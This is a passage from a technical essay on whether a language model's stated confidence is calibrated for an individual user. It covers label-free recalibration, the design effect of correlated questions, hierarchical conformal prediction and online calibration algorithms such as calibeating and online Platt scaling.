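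*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form of this limit. If two populations can't be told apart without labels, and their accuracies at some confidence lie √δ above and √δ below the same value, any correction of that confidence adds at least δ to the expected squared error for one of them. The programmers' accuracies lie 0.15 above and below 0.75, so δ is 0.0225. A confidence of 0.75 adds exactly this much error for each, and any other value adds more for one of the two.

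### Newer methods that need no labels

Nobody appears to have published a replication of few-shot recalibration on newer models. The original tests used only multiple-choice questions and took confidence from token probabilities. Li and colleagues leave open-ended answers and chat models to future work. Several later methods also try to adjust confidence to new questions without grading the answers, but most need more questions than a user asks in one session.

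*Thermometer* (2024) predicts the best temperature for a new task from unlabelled questions. On MMLU, its predicted temperatures were close to those that ordinary temperature scaling found using all of a subject's labels. A single temperature is a simpler correction than a precision curve, but predicting it also depends on learning from other tasks.

Dey and colleagues use evidence about each answer instead of identifying the topic. They train a probe on graded answers to other questions. The probe is a separate model that predicts whether an answer is right, using information such as the language model's internal states. They then apply it to ungraded answers from the new population and fit a curve that gives the probe's average prediction at each confidence level. The probe doesn't need to be accurate on each question, because only its average error at each confidence level affects the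 result. A probe that detected the model's difficulty with calculations could produce a different curve for each of the chemistry students.

But this takes many more questions. Dey and colleagues used 500 ungraded prompts from the new population. They show that the excess squared error, apart from bias in the probe, shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3) for n prompts. Ignoring constants, this is 0.016 for 500 prompts and 0.14 for 20, and 0.14 is larger than most of the errors a developer would want to correct.

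Other methods compare a chat model with a reference model. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, correct a chat model's confidence using the base model it comes from, which is often better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also uses the pre-trained model. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, its method reduced the ECE of DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat from 26.6% to 1.7%, about as low as temperature scaling achieves with labels. But these results are averages over whole question sets, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found large miscalibrated regions in base models too. If a user's questions fall in such a region, the method would correct the chat model's confidence towards a miscalibrated reference. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also requires an approximately calibrated reference, but suggests updating the correction as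 new unlabelled questions arrive, which would suit a user's session.

A model can also adjust its confidence by answering the same question several times. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on unlabelled questions from a new task, using the share of its sampled answers that agreed as the target for its stated confidence. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that another method had calibrated on mathematics. It was well calibrated on a different set of mathematics problems, but its ECE on NQ's factual questions was 0.730. Training on unlabelled NQ questions reduced this to 0.290.

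Agreement could distinguish the two chemistry students if the model's answers vary more on calculations than on facts, but not the programmers, because the same questions produce the same samples. It also fails when a model repeats a mistake. If the model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, its target confidence is 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between agreement and the true chance of being right. Without labels, however, a developer can't measure that gap for a particular user.

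## How much a user's own related questions can show

A user who checks the model's answers can compare the share that are right with the confidence the model stated. Her record is the most direct evidence of whether the model is calibrated for her, but it is usually weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated answers would be. People tend to ask several questions about the same thing, and whatever makes a model get one wrong can make it get the others wrong too.

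### One value behind fifty answers

Suppose a student writing a lab report asks a model fifty questions that all depend on the density of the same liquid. The model states a density in its first answer and uses it in all the others. It has an 80% chance of stating the right value, so it gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Each confidence is correct, because if the student repeated the session many times, each answer would be right in 80% of the sessions. But in the one session she has, the fifty answers are either all right or all wrong.

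So every confidence can be correct even when the share of right answers is far from 80%. User calibration concerns the expected share, which here is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%. If the answers were independent, fifty wrong answers at 0.8 confidence would be practically impossible. Here the answers are all right or all wrong together, so this happens in one session out of five, and the student learns no more about the model's calibration from it than from a single wrong answer.

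The correlation also changes her risk, even though the fifty confidences are the same either way. If the answers were independent, she could expect about ten mistakes in the report. When they all depend on one density, she instead has an 80% chance of a flawless report and a 20% chance of a worthless one.

### How many independent answers a record is worth

Most records lie between these extremes. Suppose a user has received n answers at the same confidence, with m answers in each session. Each answer has a chance p of being right, so its outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Outcomes from different sessions are independent, and any two outcomes from the same session have correlation ρ.

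1. The number of right answers in one session has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The first term comes from the m answers themselves and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different answers.
2. This equals mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. There are n/m independent sessions, so the variance of the accuracy over all n answers is (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, a term from survey statistics, where people in the same household or village often give similar answers. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would carry as much information. In the lab report, m = 50 and ρ = 1, so the design effect is 50 and the fifty answers carry as much information as one.

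For 200 answers with an accuracy of 0.8, the formula gives:

| Sessions | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1 answer | any | 1.0 | 200 | ±0.055 |
| 40 of 5 answers | 0.3 | 2.2 | 91 | ±0.08 |
| 10 of 20 answers | 0.1 | 2.9 | 69 | ±0.09 |
| 10 of 20 answers | 0.3 | 6.7 | 30 | ±0.14 |

With ten sessions of 20 questions and ρ = 0.3, the 200 answers give about as much information as 30 independent ones. A user who finds 80% of them right can conclude only that her long-run accuracy is probably between 66% and 94%. Asking more questions in the same sessions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 10/0.3, or about 33, independent answers.

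Many of the calibration errors in the earlier examples are too small to detect in such a record. For the chemistry student who asks mostly for calculations, 66% of the model's answers are right at a recalibrated confidence of 0.75, a gap of 0.09. To measure accuracy to within ±0.05, a user with sessions like these would need about 1,650 graded answers at the same confidence, from more than 80 sessions.

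If her 200 answers are instead spread evenly over five levels of confidence, each level has only four answers per session. The design effect is 1.9, and the effective sample size at each level is 21. The margin is ±0.17, only slightly wider than with all 200 answers at one level, because most answers from the same session repeat the same information. But one bad session can lower the accuracy at all five levels, so they are not independent checks.

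The value ρ = 0.3 is assumed for illustration. It would arise if each answer had probability s of depending on a fact shared across the session, and were otherwise independent. The correlation between two answers would then be s², so ρ = 0.3 means that about 55% of the answers depend on the shared fact. The same correlation would arise if the chance of a right answer varied between sessions, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

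Ordinary benchmarks can't supply ρ for real users, because they don't record which questions one person would ask together. A service with graded chat logs could estimate it from how much accuracy varies between sessions. If S² is the variance of accuracy across sessions of m answers, then

ρ = (m·S²/(p(1 − p)) − 1)/(m − 1).

If answers were independent, accuracy across 20-question sessions would have a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.23 for a within-session correlation of ρ = 0.3. One user's record is too short to estimate ρ well. If she has ten sessions and observes a standard deviation of 0.23, a rough 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.1 to 1.

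This calculation may still be optimistic because it treats sessions as independent. A programmer who asks about the same software library every week may get answers with the same error each time, so ten sessions may provide little more information than one. One very long session can also reduce the effective sample size. If one session has 110 answers and nine others have 10 each, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 falls to about 10, unless the user gives every session equal weight.

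### Gaps that appear without miscalibration

A user who calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) from her own record will nearly always find some error, even if every confidence is correct. Suppose she has 20 independent answers, each with a correct confidence of 0.8. Exactly 16 will be right only 22% of the time, and her observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by an average of 0.07.

For larger records, the average gap is about 0.8 times the standard error, so both small samples and related questions increase it:

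| Record with every confidence correct | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|
| 200 independent answers at 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 200 answers at 0.8 in 10 sessions, ρ = 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 20 independent answers at 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 20 independent answers, four each at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 50 answers at 0.8 that depend on one fact | 0.32 |

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) examines this bias in simulated models with realistic distributions of confidence. For every measure it compares, the bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks. Measured ECE is therefore most misleading for users whose model is well calibrated.

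The number of bins also matters, because more bins leave fewer answers in each, which adds noise, while fewer bins let opposite errors cancel. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of answers, and use them to find the number of bins that minimises the bias. Twenty answers are hardly enough for more than one or two bins, so a user with that many might detect general overconfidence but not the confidence levels at which it occurs.

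Another approach is to learn a correction to the model's confidence from part of the record and test it on the rest, as *V-ECE* (2026) does by measuring how much a learned correction improves predictions on held-out data. Noise in the correction can only lower this estimate, whereas noise raises ECE. To estimate the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, the correction only has to identify whether the confidence is too high or too low.

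Even the direction of a calibration error is hard to establish from a short record. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. A user with 20 independent answers at that confidence will find fewer than 16 right 76% of the time, but she would also find fewer than 16 right 37% of the time if the model were correctly calibrated. Such a result therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is overconfident rather than correctly calibrated.

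Standard corrections for noise don't solve the problem of related questions. One such correction subtracts the expected noise, p(1 − p)/n, from the squared gap. For 200 answers at 0.8, this removes 0.0008. If the answers come from ten sessions with ρ = 0.3, the actual noise is 0.0054, so the correction removes only 15% of it.

A user can avoid this by treating each session as a single observation. She subtracts average confidence from accuracy in each session, averages the ten differences, and divides their standard deviation by √10 to get a standard error. This accounts for the correlation within sessions without an estimate of ρ. The average difference is also signed, so its expected value is zero if the model is calibrated. With only ten sessions, though, she needs a margin of about ±0.17 instead of the table's ±0.14.

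### Whether a person's phrasing shifts the confidence

Besides asking related questions, a user tends to phrase her requests in the same way, which also connects the answers she gets. If her phrasing raises the model's confidence by 0.1 every time, the error will not average out over her record, though it could cancel across the population if other people's phrasing lowers the confidence.

Xia and colleagues tested how wording affects the confidence of 11 language models. They kept each question the same and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared the models' confidence in answers with the same meaning.

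The stated confidence hardly changed on average when the question was reworded. Its standard deviation across wordings was 0.014, averaged over questions, models and four datasets, and 0.038 for GPT-4o. Rewording the request for a confidence instead raised the standard deviation to 0.087. These requests asked for a number from 0 to 1, a percentage, a number from 0 to 10, or a phrase such as "Highly Likely".

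Some individual cases were much worse. When asked about the element with the symbol Ti in ten different wordings, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer each time, but it stated a confidence of 1 for five wordings and 0 for the other five. Rewording also changed some answers. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 88% of the wordings produced an answer with the same meaning as the answer to the default wording.

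These results don't show whether a habitual phrasing has a persistent effect, because they measure how far the confidences spread and not in which direction. Write the confidence for question i with wording t as

C(i, t) = c(i) + a(t) + e(i, t).

Here c(i) is the average for the question, a(t) is a shift that the wording causes on every question, and e(i, t) varies from question to question. A spread of 0.087 could come entirely from a(t) or entirely from e(i, t). If it came from a(t), a user who always uses one wording would typically have a shift of about 0.09 on every answer. If it came from e(i, t) and the variation is independent across questions, her average shift over 100 questions would be about 0.009.

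Some of the variation in a model's confidence across different ways of asking for it must be persistent, at least for very confident models. Xia and colleagues converted phrases to numbers, and the highest, "Almost Certain", became 0.95. A model that would state 1.0 when asked for a number is therefore assigned at most 0.95 whenever a user asks for a phrase. The study also found that confidences from different numerical requests correlated more strongly with each other than with those from phrases, but correlation can't detect a constant shift, because two wordings are perfectly correlated even if one always produces a confidence 0.1 higher than the other.

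Some evidence suggests that persistent shifts can be small. In the test of GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro described earlier, ECE varied by at most 0.03 between five wordings of the prompt on each of the six subjects listed. A larger constant shift in confidence would probably have caused larger differences, since the model's errors there were mostly too big to cancel. But researchers wrote those prompts, and real users also differ in spelling, language and how much background they give. Neither study varied the wording of the questions themselves.

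### What a service can promise a new user

A service usually has no graded answers from a new user, but it may have some from other users. If the new user is like a random draw from the same population, the service can offer a guarantee that accounts for the correlation between each person's questions. Methods for this come from conformal prediction, which gives a prediction set instead of a confidence. For a multiple-choice question, the set is a shortlist of options.

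Ordinary split conformal prediction assumes that the graded questions and the new one are all exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails when data come in groups, such as several measurements from each patient. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) extended conformal prediction to grouped data in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) developed hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP) in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. HCP requires only that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the observations within each group are exchangeable.

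With users as the groups, HCP works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is higher when a possible answer looks less plausible, such as 1 minus the model's probability for an option.
2. Take K users with graded questions that played no part in choosing the score, and compute the score of the correct answer to each question.
3. Give each user a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among her questions. Put the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinite score, which stands for the new user.
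4. Find the smallest threshold with a total weight of at least 1 − α at or below it.
5. Show the new user every possible answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The set then contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). The precision depends on the number of users, just as it depended on the number of sessions for the single record. The service needs at least nine users for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%, however many questions each has answered. With fewer users, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

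Dunn and colleagues had proposed several other ways to handle the groups. Lee and colleagues compared three of them with HCP in a simulation with a target coverage of 80%. Half of the groups went into fitting the prediction model and half into setting the threshold:

| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Average width, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 81.3% | 3.84 |
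| Average the groups' score distributions | 76.6% | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Find a threshold in each group, then one across groups | 89.4% | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| Use one random observation from each group | 81.8% | 80.5% | 3.85 |

The last method avoids the design effect because it never uses two questions from the same person. Its average coverage is good, but the result depends heavily on which observations it draws. Averaging the groups' distributions is the same as using HCP with a slightly higher permitted miss rate, so its coverage falls short when there are few groups.

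A service can apply the same idea to confidence by taking one random answer at 0.8 from each of 1,000 users and measuring the share that are right. With 95% probability, this share is within 0.043 of the expected accuracy for a random user's answer at that confidence, however correlated each user's questions are. This method also weights every user equally, whereas population calibration gives a person who asks a hundred times as many questions a hundred times the weight.

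But the guarantee is still an average over the users who might arrive. A 90% guarantee holds even if one user in ten gets a wrong set every time and the others never do.

### Limiting how many users do badly

A stronger guarantee limits the average of the *squared* miss rate, which gives more weight to users with high rates. Lee and colleagues call this second-moment coverage and prove it for repeated outcomes of the same input. If a user's miss rate is a, two independent observations for that user are both misses with probability a². The method can therefore control the average of a² by counting how often both observations in a pair are misses, without knowing any individual a.

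The same argument applies to users if each user's questions are independent draws from her own distribution. If misses on paired questions are positively correlated, double misses happen more often than a², so the guarantee still holds but the sets become wider. With a correlation of 0.3 and the same miss rate for everyone, that rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3%. A developer could reduce the widening by pairing questions from different sessions.

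Lee and Ren extend the idea to higher moments. If the average of the miss rate to the power k is at most αᵏ, then the share of cases with a miss rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)ᵏ. For users and an α of 0.1, this gives:

| Miss rate | Average controlled (k = 1) | Second moment (k = 2) | Third moment (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | at most 50% of users | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% or more | at most 20% of users | 4% | 0.8% |
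| 100% | at most 10% of users | 1% | 0.1% |

Controlling the second moment is a large improvement over controlling the average, but on a service with a million users it still allows 40,000 of them to have a miss rate of 50%. To bring that number below one, the service would have to control the ninth moment. The threshold would then be finite only with about a billion graded users, each with at least nine graded questions. Lee and colleagues regard higher moments as impractical unless the number of groups is massive. Guaranteeing a bound for every user would require taking the limit as the moment's order k grows, which the impossibility results for unknown subsets rule out.

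Controlling the second moment requires less widening of the intervals when the scores already account for differences between cases. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, outcomes varied much more for some inputs than for others, and the target miss rate was 20%. With intervals of the same width everywhere, HCP had an average miss rate of 20%, but its average squared miss rate was 0.111, far above the target of 0.04. The second-moment method reduced this to 0.041 by widening all the intervals, which halved the average miss rate to 10%. When the score adjusted the widths to the local variation, HCP alone reached 0.041, so the stronger guarantee required almost no extra widening.

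If users differ in ways the score doesn't capture, everyone gets longer shortlists to protect the few for whom the model does badly. The score provides most of the protection when it does capture those differences.

Lee and Ren's method doesn't require several graded questions from the same user. It draws a weighting at random, such as a profile of what one user asks about, and assigns it two graded examples, which could come from other people. It then counts the pairs in which both examples are misses, giving a pair more weight if both questions fit the profile.

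This takes many graded answers when profiles are narrow. If each profile covers 1% of all questions, only one random pair in 10,000 has both questions in a given profile. For an α of 0.1, a finite threshold requires about a million pairs, or two million graded answers. As with group calibration, the result covers only users whose questions within a profile are typical.

### A few outcomes from the new user

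HCP ignores any outcomes the new user has already reported, so her record can't make her prediction sets more precise. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses those outcomes. Her record is incomplete while the other users' records are complete, which breaks the symmetry that HCP needs. The method therefore picks another user at random, removes that person from the calibration data, and treats the new user as if her record will eventually reach the same length as that person's. It uses half of her outcomes to adjust the predictions to her and the other half to help set the threshold.

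They tested this on the incomes of recent immigrants in California, with geographic areas as the groups and a target coverage of 90%. The average interval was about $523,000 wide with no outcomes from the new area, $316,000 with five, and $175,000 with twenty. A method that used only the new area's own data gave infinite intervals until it had twenty outcomes, when its intervals averaged $211,000.

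Some of this narrowing occurs because the original intervals were wider than necessary. Coverage was 98.3% with no outcomes and 93.8% with twenty. In a simulation, twenty outcomes reduced the interval width from 34.2 to 26.7 when the method used them only to set the threshold, and to 13.6 when it also used them to adjust the predictions. However, differences between groups made up over 90% of the variation that known group features left unexplained in that simulation, so users who differ less from each other would gain less from a few outcomes.

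The guarantee still holds only on average across groups, even though the sets now depend on the new group's data. It also assumes that observations within a group are independent given what the group is like, and that a group's size is unrelated to its outcomes. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations of the size assumption did little harm in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover such cases. Data from chat users could easily violate both assumptions, for example if the users with the most graded answers are professionals who ask harder questions and return to the same problem for days.

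## Calibration on one stream when outcomes are reported back

A method that adjusts to a new user's outcomes usually still assumes something about her questions, for example that their order carries no information. A service can drop such assumptions if it learns whether each answer was right before it states its confidence in the next one. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecasting method can then be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. A service could run this method separately for each user, so the guarantee would cover every user who reports her outcomes, however unusual or closely related her questions are.

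Suppose a user has received T answers. Let n(p) be the number given with confidence p, and r(p) the number of those that were right. The calibration error of her stream is

(1/T) Σ |r(p) − p·n(p)|, summed over all confidences p.

This is the expected calibration error (ECE) of her own record, with a separate bin for each confidence value.

### Why the confidence has to be partly random

A deterministic forecaster uses a fixed rule to compute its next confidence from the record so far. Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that every such rule is miscalibrated on some sequence of outcomes. V'yugin (2008) gives such a sequence in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, where the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In a chat, this would mean that the model's answers are right whenever its confidence is below 0.5 and wrong otherwise. The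 gap between confidence and accuracy is then at least 0.5 at every confidence the rule uses, so the ECE never falls below 0.5.

Learning from past outcomes doesn't help. Suppose the rule starts at 0.8 and then sets each confidence to the share of answers that have been right so far. On Oakes's sequence, the first answer is wrong, so the next confidence is 0, and that answer is right. The next confidences are 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.43. Every answer at 0.50 is wrong, and every answer at a lower confidence is right. About half of the answers are right and the average confidence approaches 0.5, but no single confidence value is calibrated.

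The failure depends on treating confidences as close as 0.49 and 0.50 as entirely separate. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2022) define a weaker property, continuous calibration, which groups nearby confidences together using weights that change gradually. They prove that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee this property on every sequence.

Ordinary calibration requires the forecaster to choose its confidence at random. The outcome may depend on the whole record and even on the probabilities with which the forecaster picks each confidence, but not on the value it draws. A chat easily meets this condition because whether the answer is right doesn't depend on the confidence the service then attaches to it. The randomised forecasts of Zhao and colleagues have to spread widely around a single outcome, but here the forecaster only has to choose randomly between two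 neighbouring values, such as 0.70 and 0.71.

### One algorithm on eight answers

Foster and Hart's algorithm uses only the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each value x it keeps the gap G(x) = r(x) − x·n(x), the number of right answers at x beyond what the confidence implied. A positive gap means that x has been too low, and a negative gap that it has been too high. Before each answer, the algorithm does the following:

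1. If some value has a gap of zero, use it as the confidence.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive gap and the upper a negative one. Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0 can't be negative and the gap at 1 can't be positive.
3. Draw one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

With only three values, a run might look like this. The gaps are those before each answer:

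| Answer | Gap at 0 | Gap at 0.5 | Gap at 1 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | right |
| 2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 3 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | right |
| 4 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 0.5 (drawn) | wrong |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | right |
| 6 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 1 (drawn) | right |
| 7 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 0.5 (drawn) | right |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 (drawn) | right |

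Before the fourth answer no gap is zero, so the algorithm draws 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The sum of the squared gaps grows or shrinks mainly according to the product G × (outcome − confidence). The average of this product over the draw is

right answer: 2/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 1/3 × (−1) × 0 = 1/6

wrong answer: 2/3 × 0.5 × (−0.5) + 1/3 × (−1) × (−1) = 1/6.

The average is the same whichever way the answer turns out, so no sequence of outcomes can exploit the algorithm. The average is also proportional to the distance between the two neighbours, so a finer grid makes it smaller.

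After the eighth answer the gaps are +1, +1 and −1, which gives an ECE of 3/8. More answers would lower this, but not to zero. If 75% of answers are right and the algorithm can output only 0.5 or 1, every available confidence is at least 0.25 off. Foster and Hart describe an equally simple variant that uses average gaps instead of total ones and reduces the long-run error to 1/(2N), the lowest possible on such a grid, which is 0.05 for steps of 0.1. V'yugin proves that no randomised forecaster can bring the error to zero on every sequence if its possible forecasts always stay some minimum distance apart.

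### What the rates mean for 50, 500 or 5,000 answers

A finer grid reduces rounding error but leaves fewer answers at each value. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains how the classical rate comes from this tradeoff. With m values and T answers, the total error (the ECE times T) has a part of order √(mT) from imperfect balancing and a part of order T/m from rounding. The two parts are equal when m is about T^(1/3), which gives a total error of order T^(2/3) and an ECE of order T^(−1/3).

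Many papers instead study ε-calibration, which ignores errors up to a fixed tolerance ε, such as 0.05. The expected error beyond the tolerance then falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of answers. Gupta and Ramdas prove that no forecaster who states a single number can beat this rate on every sequence. Leaving out a constant factor that depends on ε, the rate gives 0.14 for 50 answers, 0.045 for 500 and 0.014 for 5,000.

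Constants matter a great deal for records this short. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give a bound that includes them. For m evenly spaced values, the expected squared calibration error is at most about

1/(4m²) + m(ln T + 1)/T,

and the expected ECE is at most the square root of this.

Gupta and Ramdas obtain much smaller bounds by letting the forecaster state a narrow interval, such as 0.7 to 0.8. A right answer then counts towards the upper end and a wrong one towards the lower end. When no value is already close to calibrated, their algorithm picks two neighbours where the lower has been too low and the upper too high, so either outcome corrects one of them. It needs no randomisation, and the ECE is at most 1/(2m) + m/T on every sequence. With the best m for each length, the two bounds are:

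| Answers with known outcomes | Single number: expected ECE at most | Interval: ECE at most | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.20 | up to 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 0.06 | up to 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.02 | up to 0.02 |

With 50 answers, the guarantee for a single number is worthless, since always forecasting 0.5 also keeps the ECE at or below 0.5. With 500, it rules out only severe miscalibration. Even with 5,000, more than most users will ever check, answers given a confidence of 0.8 could be right only 66% of the time. The bounds for intervals look far better, but partly because intervals are scored more leniently. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a narrow interval is almost as useful to a layperson as a single number, which is reasonable for a width of 0.02 but less so for 0.20.

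These bounds are for the worst possible sequence, and the error will usually be smaller on ordinary streams. They hold however strongly the outcomes are correlated, so they don't depend on the effective sample size. For the student whose fifty answers all depend on one wrong density, a constant confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of 0.8, while the interval method keeps the ECE to 0.2 or less. But she has to find out that the first answer was wrong before she asks the second question, and she may learn it only when her report comes back.

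If outcomes arrive late, the service can run several copies of the algorithm in turn. Suppose the service learns the outcome of each answer by the time it gives the tenth answer after that one. Ten copies can then each handle every tenth answer, and the ECE of the whole stream is at most the average ECE of the copies. But for a user with 500 answers, each copy handles only 50, so theאguarantee is the one for a stream of 50 answers.

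Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, improved the classical rate for the first time. They lowered the exponent 2/3 by an unspecified amount, which is too small to matter for one user. They translated the problem into a game on a row of cells, each standing for a small range of confidences. A plus sign in a cell means that answers there have been right too often for the stated confidence, and a minus sign means that they have been right too rarely. In each round, one player points to an empty cell, and the other may erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to the right before placing a new sign in it. Erasing a sign corresponds to using a new answer to offset an earlier calibration error. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy that leaves few enough signs to beat the old rate.

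Their proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but gives no practical way to compute its forecasts. Zhang gave an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as T^(7/2). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) then proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. If the constants were equal, the new error bound would be 3% lower than the T^(2/3) bound for 5,000 answers, and half as large for about 10^81 answers.

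Further progress is also limited, because Dagan and colleagues prove that some sequences force a total error of order T^0.54389 or more on every forecaster, even if nobody adapts the outcomes to the forecasts. Ignoring constants, this bound gives an ECE of 0.17 for 50 answers, 0.06 for 500 and 0.02 for 5,000.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The algorithm run on eight answers didn't use the questions, so it can end up calibrated but uninformative, like the dummy estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5. Foster and Hart compare two forecasters of weather that alternates between rain and sunshine. Both are calibrated, although one forecasts a 100% chance of rain before every rainy day and 0% before every sunny day, while the other always forecasts 50%. When Gupta and Ramdas ran an older hedging algorithm on historical rain data, it ended up forecasting the average frequency of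 rain.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes among answers with the same confidence. It is low if the forecaster separates correct answers from incorrect ones well, whatever confidence it assigns to each group. Both weather forecasters have a calibration score of 0, but the Brier score distinguishes them because their refinement scores are 0 and 0.25.

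Foster and Hart therefore ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing this ability to sort. Their solution, which they call calibeating, is to reduce the Brier score of an existing forecast by its whole calibration score. Their procedure replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers among earlier answers with the same original confidence. It resembles histogram binning, but it uses one user's outcomes and updates after each one.

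Suppose half of a user's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are 70% right, and half have a confidence of 0.7 and are 50% right. Three ways of setting the confidence compare as follows in the long run:

| Confidence | Refinement score | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.7) | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Running average (0.6 for all) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Calibeating (0.7 and 0.5) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |

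The guarantee holds for any sequence of answers and confidences. If the original forecaster uses B different confidence values, the Brier score after calibeating T answers exceeds the original refinement score by at most B(ln T + 1)/T. In the example, this bound falls below the gain of 0.04 after about 340 answers. If the model used ten confidence values and had the same calibration score, it would take about 2,200 answers. Foster and Hart prove that no procedure can guarantee an excess of a smaller order than (ln T)/T.

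The simple procedure isn't guaranteed to be calibrated itself, because its forecasts can fail on an Oakes sequence. Foster and Hart give a randomised version that is also calibrated. In *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), the original forecaster can be a machine-learning model, and a second procedure corrects each forecast as it arrives. A chat service could likewise have the language model sort answers by confidence and use the user's outcomes to correct the confidence values.

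### Updating two numbers instead of many

Calibeating estimates each confidence value's accuracy separately, which is slow for a user with few outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, first fit a correction with only two parameters, a and b:

new confidence = sigmoid(a · logit(C) + b).

Here logit(C) is the log-odds of the original confidence, and the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Ordinary Platt scaling fits the two parameters once, on a fixed set of graded answers. The online version starts at a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the confidence unchanged, and adjusts both after each outcome. A wrong answer with an original confidence of 0.9 therefore also lowers the adjusted confidence of later answers that start at 0.8.

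Gupta and Ramdas prove that, on any sequence, the total log-loss exceeds that of the best fixed a and b in hindsight by at most a multiple of ln T. This bound is weak for a short stream. If a² + b² is at most 4, their explicit bound on the excess for the algorithm they used is 0.68 per answer after 500 answers and 0.09 after 5,000. Always saying 0.5 gives a log-loss of 0.69 per answer. Even the best fixed a and b may leave the confidences miscalibrated, because no choice of a and b can correct every pattern of errors.

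They therefore add calibeating on top, in two versions. Tracking replaces each corrected confidence with the accuracy observed so far in its bin. Hedging runs a randomised algorithm like the one above inside each bin, which guarantees calibration on any sequence. With bins of width w, the expected ECE is at most w/2 + 2/(w√T). Even with the best width, this bound is 0.43 for 500 answers and 0.24 for 5,000, higher than for a forecaster who ignores the questions, because the algorithm now has to learn from each bin's outcomes separately.

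In the experiments, both methods did much better than these bounds suggest. Gupta and Ramdas trained random forests, a standard method for tabular data, on four public datasets and then tested them on streams whose composition changed gradually. In one stream, the model predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit, and later customers tended to be older. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the original model and than Platt scaling fitted once. Tracking had the lowest calibration error on every dataset, with almost no loss of sharpness, although it has no calibration guarantee.

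Refitting ordinary Platt scaling every few hundred answers did nearly as well as the online method on the real data. The online method was clearly better only on simulated streams with stronger drift. In one of these, the original model eventually predicted the opposite of what happened, and a negative value of a reversed its predictions. All of these streams had thousands of outcomes, all known, so they are weak evidence about how well either method would work for a chat user in her first few weeks.

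### A guarantee about the record, not the next answer

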